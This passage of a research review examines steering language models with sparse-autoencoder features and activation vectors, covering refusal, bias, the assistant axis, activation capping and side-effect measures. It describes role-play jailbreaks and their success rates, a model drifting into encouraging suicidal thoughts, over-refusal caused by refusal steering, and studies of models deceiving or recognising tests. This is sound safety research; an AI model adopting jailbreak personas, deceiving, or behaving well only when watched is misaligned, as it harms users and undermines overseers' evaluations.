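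The main XSTest score probably comes from different features than the HarmBench ones used in the sweep. CorrSteer-A turned an average of 17 right XSTest answers into wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 4, whereas steering at normal strength in the sweep must have done this to at least 33. Cho and colleagues also mention weak correlations between features and outcomes on XSTest, which suggests that they selected a separate set for that test. If so, the main score provides no information about the HarmBench features' side effects, and the sweep is the only direct evidence of them.

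### One refusal feature at one layer

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off when they steered with a single feature (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*). They used Phi-3 Mini, a small model that Microsoft had already trained extensively for safety, and trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after its sixth layer.

To find candidates, the researchers asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal, which numbered fewer than 100. They then steered with candidates on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark that includes disguised harmful requests, and chose the feature that increased refusals most strongly and consistently. The method needs neither a contrast set nor correlations, but like CorrSteer-P, it tests candidates by steering.

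O'Brien and colleagues steer by clamping, which sets a feature's activation to a fixed value. Clamping to 12 adds 9 units of the feature's decoder direction if the feature is already at 3, and 12 units if it is inactive. They chose a clamp of 10 as a compromise between safety and usefulness, and 12 for stronger refusal. They repeated the experiment with a refusal feature in the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1 8B. The table gives percentages.

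| Measure | Phi-3, unsteered | Phi-3, clamp 10 | Phi-3, clamp 12 | LLaMA, unsteered | LLaMA, clamp 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, WildGuard | 58.33 | 90.65 | 96.02 | 59.81 | 79.97 |
| Harmless requests refused, WildGuard | 6.03 | 40.63 | 68.36 | 3.07 | 11.85 |
| Harmful requests refused, XSTest | 90.50 | 92.00 | 94.00 | 96.00 | 95.00 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 21.60 | 36.40 | 45.60 | 8.00 | 60.65 |
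| Attacks that succeed over several turns | 55.92 | 42.74 | 32.58 | – | – |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80 | 58.62 | 35.98 | 67.95 | 59.09 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.00 | 60.11 | 53.82 | 68.71 | 64.59 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50 | 69.98 | 35.56 | 78.85 | 60.65 |

Phi-3 refused many more harmful WildGuard requests, but also many more harmless ones. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes the two, fell from 1.76 to 1.56 with a clamp of 10 and to 1.28 with a clamp of 12. LLaMA's fell only from 2.12 to 2.02. Most of the gain therefore came from a lower threshold for refusing, and Phi-3 also became somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. LLaMA's XSTest figures look much worse, but the 60.65% reported as its refusal rate on harmless requests is identical to its GSM8K score, so one of the two may be a copying error.

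The multi-turn attacks, in which an automated attacker tries to draw out harmful content over a conversation, are a more independent test because O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their choice of feature on WildGuard. The average success rate fell at both strengths, but with a clamp of 10 the rate for one of the five topics rose slightly, from 23.7% to 27.5%.

O'Brien and colleagues found that steering lowered Phi-3's benchmark scores because the model answered more questions incorrectly, including on harmless subjects such as maths. They found no case in which it refused a benchmark question. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C much more often than any other letter.

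O'Brien and colleagues then steered with a feature that makes the model discuss Western philosophy, and this could lower benchmark scores even more than the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come from strong steering with a single feature, whether or not that feature is related to safety. They suggest steering only when needed, for example when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe.

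### Social bias

#### CorrSteer on BBQ

All three CorrSteer variants raised Gemma's average scores on both halves of BBQ. If the model had only answered "unknown" more often, its score on the disambiguated half would have fallen.

Cho and colleagues selected a separate set of features for each half, so these gains could still come from a general shift towards or away from answering "unknown". In practice, nobody would know in advance which kind of question the model was about to receive. They also applied each set to the other half, which is a better check. The features selected for ambiguous questions raised the disambiguated score from 75.42% to 76.10%, and those selected for disambiguated questions raised the ambiguous score from 59.10% to 60.85%. Neither set can be working just by making "unknown" more or less likely, because that would have lowered the score on the other half.

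The gains may have little to do with bias. When Cho and colleagues steered with features selected for MMLU, the score on ambiguous BBQ questions rose to 64.01%, higher than the 62.08% from features selected on those questions. The MMLU features slightly lowered the disambiguated score, from 75.42% to 74.62%. Cho and colleagues suggest that some feature sets capture reasoning patterns common to multiple-choice tests. Another explanation is that steering made the model follow the answer format more closely, which they also report for BBQ.

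The feature descriptions are consistent with the second explanation. Many of the features for ambiguous BBQ in Gemma relate to code, punctuation and document structure. The LLaMA set includes a feature at layer 15 for neutrality and balance, but its coefficient is only 0.26.

Cho and colleagues also report accuracy, which doesn't show whether the remaining errors follow stereotypes. Two models could make the same number of mistakes on the ambiguous questions even if one always blamed the older person and the other chose at random. A separate bias score for BBQ would distinguish them.

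#### Stereotypes in GPT-2

In a smaller experiment, Cho and colleagues used GPT-2 and a dataset of stereotyped text called EMGSD. For each of six demographic categories, they selected features by correlation and added the positively correlated ones or subtracted the negatively correlated ones. Unlike in the main method, they used each feature's largest activation over the tokens of a text. They scored the results with the classifier that came with the dataset.

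The fairness score rose in every category, including from 0.18 to 0.62 for gender and from 0.31 to 0.77 for race. These are large changes, but the comparison did not measure fluency, and steered text that was incoherent or no longer mentioned the group might also count as fair. The classifier detected fewer stereotypes, but this does not establish that the model had become less biased.

Steering in the opposite direction had little effect. The bias score rose in three of the six categories, by at most 0.03, stayed the same for race, and fell for religion and LGBTQ+ people. The unsteered scores were already 0.85 or higher, so they had little room to rise. Cho and colleagues nevertheless warn that their method can amplify bias in all categories, and say that gender bias rose from 0.177 to 0.922. But 0.177 is a fairness score. The bias score for gender rose from 0.897 to 0.922.

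#### Anthropic's 2024 case study

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), chose features by the text that activates them. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias or political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet and steered with each one separately, varying the steering factor from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range.

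Two features reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a steering factor of 5, a feature for multiple perspectives and balance lowered the overall bias score by about 3% without reducing BBQ accuracy. Bias fell more for age (17%) and disability (7%). The other feature, for neutrality and impartiality, slightly reduced accuracy.

This is better evidence of reduced bias than the CorrSteer results, because the researchers measured the bias score and accuracy together. It is still limited, because they singled out these two features after testing 29, which makes a chance result more likely, and they estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples.

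Other features had unexpected effects. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% as the factor rose from −5 to 5, and increased age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature fires do not reliably predict what steering with it will do. One possible explanation is the distinction that researchers drew the following year between input and output features.

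#### Vectors built for bias

Bias vectors can also be specific to the benchmark used to build them. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed eight steering vectors from BBQ training questions, one for each type of bias, such as age, gender or race. After tuning on BBQ, the vectors improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark, CLEAR-Bias, and only 1% on a third, StereoSet. The three benchmarks measure bias differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the small gain on StereoSet suggests that much of the improvement may not carry over to other settings.

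A fixed vector is also poorly suited to some kinds of bias. *DSO*, a paper from Apple on models that process images and text, reports that existing steering methods struggle to equalise outcomes across demographic groups. One of its examples is a model that fails to identify women as doctors. Suppose a model correctly identifies the doctor in 80% of pictures of male doctors and 50% of pictures of female doctors. Adding 1 to the log-odds of "doctor" for every picture would raise these rates to 92% and 73%. This narrows the gap, but it also makes the model more likely to label people who are not doctors as doctors. To close the gap without this shift, the steering would have to depend on the input. *DSO* uses reinforcement learning to optimise the steering for this purpose.

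### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Some researchers treat unwanted behaviour as part of a character that the model has adopted. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, building each one by contrasting responses that show a trait with responses that don't. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) describes these vectors as able to track and steer traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. A test of whether steering against sycophancy makes the model less agreeable in general would check whether it still agrees with users who are right.

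*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to the helpful assistant that models play by default. It used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all much larger than the models in the CorrSteer study. Each model answered the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a jester, a ghost or a consultant. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean over the fully played roles from the mean for the default assistant. This gives a contrast vector at each layer, called the assistant axis.

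#### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested the axis on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without steering, they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Given the same harmful questions without a character to play, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

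Adding the assistant axis at one middle layer significantly reduced harmful answers, while refusals increased only slightly in some models. Steered models usually still answered, but harmlessly. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist without steering, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses. With steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

Here, steering reduced the unwanted behaviour without a large increase in refusals, which neither CorrSteer nor O'Brien and colleagues achieved. But steering towards the assistant might also make the model worse at playing harmless characters, because the axis separates the default assistant from all other roles, harmful or not. Lu and colleagues point out that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon role leads to more harmful answers.

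#### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model has moved too far from the assistant. If v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, the rule at each capped layer is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the residual stream's component along the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 3, the rule adds 2 units of v when the component is 1 and nothing when it is 5. Like LISECO, which adjusts the size of its intervention at every layer, capping adds only the amount needed to reach τ.

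They set τ at the 25th percentile of the values recorded during role play and default answers, which is close to the average for the default assistant. Capping helped only when they applied it at several layers. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of the model. These settings cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

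Capping still left many harmful answers. If the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping, a 60% cut leaves a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the number of layers, their position and the threshold by comparing results on these same evaluations, so the chosen setting looks somewhat better than it is. None of the four capability tests measures over-refusal or the ability to play a harmless role.

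Capping is also meant for conversations without a jailbreak attempt. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant when users asked for help with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. However, a model's position on the axis was only moderately correlated with how often it answered harmful questions (r between 0.39 and 0.52), so capping cannot be expected to prevent every harmful answer.

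#### Other languages

Yoo and colleagues repeated the steering experiment with Qwen3-32B in nine languages. They used a jailbreak that tells the model to play an unscrupulous character, followed by 315 harmful requests in each language. Steering towards the assistant at the middle layer reduced the share of answers that gave clear and useful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering away from the assistant raised it to 57.7%.

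The measure counts only clear and useful help, so it excludes refusals, redirections and garbled answers alike. The result supports the claim that the axis affects harmful compliance, but it doesn't show whether the models stayed as helpful as those Lu and colleagues steered.

Yoo and colleagues also computed a separate assistant axis for each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, but the choice of axis had only a small effect. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis.

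The capping threshold was a bigger problem, because the model's default state in all 30 other languages was below the threshold calibrated on English. An English cap would therefore alter ordinary conversations in those languages, even though it is meant to act only after the model has drifted. It would move the model furthest in languages with little text on the web.

### Deception and laboratory use in 2026

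Accounts of Anthropic's recent models describe features mainly as tools for investigating behaviour. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic lists SAE features among the methods it tried in its alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE at a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradients to find causally important features, which is closer to the method Guo and colleagues recommend than to selecting features by correlation. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

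According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic also looked for internal representations indicating that the model recognised a test without saying so, and studied the effect of suppressing them. This can show whether a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is testing it. If so, suppressing the representations would make the measured behaviour worse. The experiment therefore has a different purpose from steering a deployed model to be safer. OpenAI's work on persona features in GPT-4o did use steering to reduce misalignment, but in models that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave.

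*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) studies sycophancy and steers with a single SAE feature at that feature's own layer. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) takes its features from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. The researchers gave a model a secret key and counted an answer as deceptive if it did not reveal the key. They strengthened or weakened individual features by five times their original activation, and kept the 112 that changed the outcome from deceptive to honest or the reverse.

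This selection rule can count other effects as deception. A model that refuses to share the key, or that produces nonsense because the steering is too strong, counts as deceptive because it doesn't reveal the key. A feature that makes the model reveal the key is more informative, but it may only make the model more talkative or more compliant. To identify features specific to deception, the researchers would also need prompts where an honest model should keep information private, and a check that the steered answers remain coherent.

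## Side effects, and comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering can raise a model's accuracy and still make it fail questions that it used to get right. Cho and colleagues measure this cost with the side effect ratio (SER):

SER = NEG / (NEG + POS)

NEG is the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and POS is the number that went from wrong to right. On MMLU with Gemma-2 2B, CorrSteer-A had an average NEG of 182 and POS of 697, so NEG/(NEG + POS) was 182/879, or 0.21. Fine-tuning had a NEG of 1,108 and a POS of 1,616, for a ratio of 0.41. The net gains were almost the same, at 515 answers for CorrSteer-A and 508 for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changed about three times as many answers.

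The table gives the SER for Gemma. A lower value is better.

| Benchmark | CorrSteer-S | CorrSteer-P | CorrSteer-A | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | – |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 | – |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 | – |
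| SimpleQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 | – |
| XSTest | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 | – |

CorrSteer-P has a lower ratio than CorrSteer-A on all eight benchmarks, although the gaps on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are small. Pruning may have removed harmful features or simply weakened the steering. CorrSteer-S has a lower ratio than CorrSteer-A on only five of the eight benchmarks, although Cho and colleagues say its ratio is lower.

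The results for LLaMA-3.1 8B are less favourable. On MMLU, CorrSteer-A made 264 right answers wrong and 299 wrong answers right. Harmful changes were therefore 0.47 of the total, a higher share than for fine-tuning in Gemma.

### What the ratio measures

SER depends partly on the accuracy gain, as a rearrangement of the formula shows:

SER = ½ × [1 − (POS − NEG) / (POS + NEG)]

The ratio is 0.5 when accuracy stays the same and below 0.5 when it rises. It depends only on the accuracy gain and how many answers switched between right and wrong. It leaves out answers that changed from one wrong option to another, although these changes are also a sign of disturbance.

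The ratio can be high even if the model has lost no knowledge. On questions where the model is guessing, almost any change to it will turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, which pushes the ratio towards 0.5. Some of the 1,108 answers that fine-tuning turned wrong may have been guesses. Fine-tuning several times with different seeds would help to distinguish changed guesses from lost knowledge, because lost knowledge should produce errors on the same questions each time.

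The low ratio on MMLU may also come from correcting Gemma's answer format. An answer that is not an option letter is already wrong, so this correction cannot make a right answer wrong. Restricting the unsteered model to the four letters raised its accuracy to 55.39%, close to CorrSteer-A's average of 55.48%. If the model always picks its most probable token, this restriction has an SER of zero, because it leaves every valid answer unchanged. On MMLU-Pro, where the steered and unsteered models were both restricted to option letters, CorrSteer-A's ratio was 0.44, close to the 0.46 for fine-tuning.

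The ratio also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose the model starts with a share p of its answers right, and steering breaks a share a of those and corrects a share b of the wrong ones. Then:

SER = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

If steering breaks 10% of right answers and corrects 10% of wrong ones, the SER is 0.2 for a model that starts at 20% accuracy and 0.8 for a model that starts at 80%. Reporting a and b separately would avoid this problem.

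The HarmBench results for LLaMA are an extreme case, and they contain the inconsistency noted in the previous section. CorrSteer-A is reported to have lost six refusals, but the unsteered model had made only two. If CorrSteer-A turned at most two answers wrong and 29 right, its ratio could be no higher than 2/31, or 0.06, but the published ratio is 0.171. CorrSteer-S and CorrSteer-P have the same problem, with three and seven answers reported as turned wrong.

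A different data split could explain this, since each random seed draws a new set of 280 test prompts, but Cho and colleagues do not say that the counts come from another seed. The draw would also have to be unusual, because even if the unsteered model refused only seven of HarmBench's 400 prompts, a random set of 280 would include two or fewer of them only about 3% of the time.

Some of the counts for rival methods are also doubtful. In the main results, mutual information raised Gemma's refusals on HarmBench by an average of 19 percentage points, but its counts show 53 refusals lost and 22 gained. These counts have no standard deviations and may describe a single run, so they are weak evidence that choosing features by correlation has fewer side effects than choosing them by mutual information.

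SER covers only the task that the researcher is steering. A model that refused every request would have an SER of zero on HarmBench, because no refusal would turn into compliance. SER on HarmBench therefore does not measure over-refusal, which rose sharply in the strength sweep in the previous section. It does not measure fluency either.

### Fine-tuning on the same questions

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the same samples that CorrSteer used to select its features. They trained for one pass over 4,000 samples and computed the loss only on the target answers.

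On MMLU, fine-tuning reached 55.75% and CorrSteer-A 55.48%, a gap of about one standard error. Restricting the model to valid letters does almost as well, so this benchmark is a weak test of how the methods differ. On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning was clearly better, at 35.32% compared with 30.93%.

None of the methods Cho and colleagues tried improved on the unsteered model's 54.44% accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell to 53.63% with CorrSteer-S, 53.10% with CorrSteer-P, 47.00% with fine-tuning, and an unstable average of 40.34% with CorrSteer-A. If the fine-tuning targets contained only the final number, the model may have learned to skip its working, which would explain the drop from fine-tuning.

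On GSM8K, fine-tuning is more accurate than CorrSteer-A but not the other CorrSteer variants, although the CorrSteer paper claims that it is more accurate than CorrSteer in general. The paper also claims that CorrSteer has a lower SER than fine-tuning on every task, but this is not true of CorrSteer-A on GSM8K or CorrSteer-S on MMLU-Pro.

Fine-tuning needs answers to imitate, while CorrSteer needs only a score for each answer the model gives. For multiple-choice questions, the answer key supplies both, so CorrSteer has no advantage in data. For refusals, fine-tuning would require someone to write or collect good examples, whereas CorrSteer can use a classifier to score the model's responses. Like other methods that learn from labels, CorrSteer depends on the labels being correct, and reversed labels would steer the model towards harm.

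Cho and colleagues report that CorrSteer can run on as few as 100 samples but needs about 4,000 for stable results. Even with 4,000, its MMLU scores varied more between runs than those of fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared with 0.09 for fine-tuning.

CorrSteer selects features with less computation than fine-tuning on the same samples, because it does not compute gradients. This comparison leaves out training SAEs for every layer, which takes far more computation than fine-tuning on 4,000 questions.

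Cho and colleagues also count reversibility as an advantage, since a user can switch the steering vectors off. But fine-tuning can be reversed too, by keeping a copy of the original weights or, with some kinds of fine-tuning, by removing a small add-on that contains all the changes. The more distinctive advantage of steering is that a researcher can list the features in use and look up descriptions of what each one responds to, although earlier sections gave reasons not to rely on those descriptions.

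### Using features selected for another task

Cho and colleagues came closer to testing wider side effects by selecting features on one benchmark and steering with them on another. The table gives Gemma's accuracy in per cent. Each row after the first shows where the features came from. For MMLU-Pro, the model could write any token.

| Features selected on | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | BBQ, disambiguated | BBQ, ambiguous |
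|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 52.23 | 14.00 | 75.42 | 59.10 |
| MMLU | 56.32 | 19.67 | 74.62 | 64.01 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.73 | 17.56 | 76.10 | 60.97 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 54.74 | 16.11 | 76.53 | 60.85 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 53.85 | 11.01 | 76.10 | 62.08 |

Accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 cases where the features came from another benchmark. The largest loss came from ambiguous BBQ features, which lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 14.00% to 11.01%. MMLU-Pro accuracy was higher with features selected on MMLU than with features selected on MMLU-Pro itself.

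Cho and colleagues interpret the transfer from BBQ to MMLU as a sign that features for reducing bias also encode general question-answering ability. Answer format is at least as likely an explanation, as with the BBQ gains in the previous section. The MMLU-Pro scores in the table are far below the 30.30% that the unsteered model gets when it has to choose a valid option, so a change in format alone could have raised them substantially.

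The four benchmarks are too similar to show what happens to other behaviour. Cho and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that features transfer poorly except between tasks with the same format. Such a comparison can also miss side effects. In the strength sweep, for example, the HarmBench features increased over-refusal but barely changed MMLU accuracy.

### AxBench: prompting came first

The main CorrSteer comparison has no prompting baseline, although an instruction such as "reply with one letter only" is an obvious one to try on MMLU. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against both prompting and fine-tuning, using the three-part score described earlier. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer to an unrelated instruction.

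For each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B, the researchers took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE features. Each concept had 72 training examples that contained it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not. For every steering method and concept, they tried 14 strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five others. In the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept.

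The table gives the average steering score, from 0 to 2, for each model. The last column shows how well each method detects the concept in text, measured as the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering, Gemma-2 2B | Steering, Gemma-2 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
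| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA (fine-tunes small added matrices) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction to detect and steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature, matched by description | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

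Prompting matched the best fine-tuning method in the smaller model and beat it by a wide margin in the larger one. SAE features also did worse than mean-difference vectors, which use the same calculation as CAA. ReFT-r1 came close to fine-tuning while adding a single direction at one layer, so being limited to one direction does not explain the low SAE scores.

The last two rows are directly relevant to correlation selection. The "description" row uses the feature whose published description supplied the concept. For the "detection" row, Wu and colleagues took each feature's largest activation in every training example and selected the feature that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. CorrSteer ranks features in a similar way, but uses the model's own answers instead of written examples. From the "description" row to the "detection" row, the detection score rose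 from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

The distinction between input and output features explains the weak SAE result better than poor descriptions do. Wu and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions account for part of the result, and a bad description could pair a concept with the wrong feature. But selecting features by detection, which avoids the descriptions, did not help.

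AxBench still differs from CorrSteer's evaluation in two important ways. A model can easily mention a bridge when a prompt tells it to, but telling it to be right about chemistry isn't enough to make it right. Each SAE method in AxBench also used only one feature at one layer, so the benchmark doesn't test sets of features like those in CorrSteer-A.

### Replies to AxBench

The output-score filter described earlier was one response to AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer another, which they call a partial rebuttal, in *Steering LLMs?*. They argue that the original test used poor labels for the features, and they replace these with topics assigned by people.

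One experiment used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For each pair of feature and tag, the researchers predicted that a post had the tag if the feature fired on more than a certain share of the post's words, then compared these predictions with the real tags. They kept only tags that appeared at least 50 times, removed features with low output scores, and took the 50 best matches. They then used these features to steer Gemma-2 9B and scored the results with AxBench's method. On several forums, the SAE features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting.

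Part of this improvement may come from easier concepts. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and looked for a feature, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs of feature and tag that matched best. Their prompting scores also rose, which suggests that a tag such as "baseball" is easier to write about than many of the original descriptions. The LoRA score comes from the original, probably harder concepts, so it is fairer to compare steering with prompting on the same tags. In that comparison, the gap in how well the text included the concept mostly closed, but a gap in the overall score remained.

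Jørgensen and Hansen also found that removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Features selected only because they fired on the right posts often steered towards the right topic. This conflicts with the detection result in AxBench, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the topics that a feature matched very closely, whereas AxBench needed a feature for every concept. A high detection score may therefore be a better guide when researchers can drop the concepts that no feature fits.

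Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend feature steering for deployed models. They call it "controlled damage" and consider it most useful in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is correct.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a more pessimistic view of SAEs in 2025. They tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2 9B and tested them on datasets and jailbreaks that were not used in training.

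An ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation vector, was almost perfect on the new data. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, the classifier did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

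This was a test of detection, so it doesn't show that SAE features steer badly. It does point to a limit on any method that selects features from an SAE's dictionary, because no ranking can find a feature for harmful intent if the dictionary doesn't contain one. Many of CorrSteer's HarmBench features seem to track the wording of refusals, which would be consistent with such a gap, although Smith and colleagues used a different model.

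The SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could do similar work. Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

The team later moved towards work it can test on current models. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple activation steering worked better than complex methods. He argues for choosing whichever method does best on a concrete task, which can still be steering.

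### Side effects on other behaviour

Two benchmarks measure how steering one behaviour changes others, which SER leaves out. Neither tests SAE features, so they show what can go wrong with steering vectors in general.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then tested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. Two of the models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and LLaMA-3.1 8B. The benchmark calls unintended changes "entanglement" and measures them as follows:

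E = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²]

Here y and y′ are the scores on a dataset before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target area. If steering raises one score by 10 points, lowers another by 10 and leaves two unchanged, the average change is zero, but E is 7.1 points. E counts improvements as well as losses because a user who wanted only the intended change would want to know about both.

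Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and for moral and political judgements. The worst loss in social behaviour was 76%. Steering to reduce hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in LLaMA. Entanglement stayed below 2% on reasoning tests.

Checking only reasoning benchmarks would therefore have missed most of the side effects. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts, which may explain why their results differ from the large MMLU losses that O'Brien and colleagues found. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target kind usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects, although for bias it often triggered on the wrong prompts.

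Siu and colleagues steered models only away from refusal, because earlier work had found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse everything. Their results therefore don't cover steering towards refusal, as CorrSteer does on HarmBench.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured a much wider range of behaviour. They built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen-2.5 7B. In each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers steered with each of these at five strengths, all below the point where the text broke down, and had another model score every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

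Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, so disturbance alone does not explain the effects.

Many side effects followed a common pattern in which answers became either more elaborate or terser. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. For instance, steering towards initiative also made answers longer and more explanatory. But answer length explained at most 19% of the measured effects, and about half of the significant effects remained after the researchers removed the common pattern.

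Side effects between two behaviours could also depend on which one the researchers steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity cannot predict this, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. The best variant of cosine similarity explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that steering with it would leave refusal unchanged.

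Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects without steering the model. They used ordinary text to estimate how a change at the steered layer would appear a few layers later, and linear probes to predict which behaviours the change would raise or lower. The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the effects it flagged as large, which would help a researcher decide what to test first.

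SAE features might produce fewer side effects than these vectors if each feature represented a narrower concept. Key Path Identification did less damage than SPARE in its own checks, but both methods use SAE features, so the result doesn't show whether SAE features have fewer side effects than the vectors. Running CorrSteer's feature sets through either benchmark would test this directly, especially with a prompt and a fine-tuned model included for comparison.
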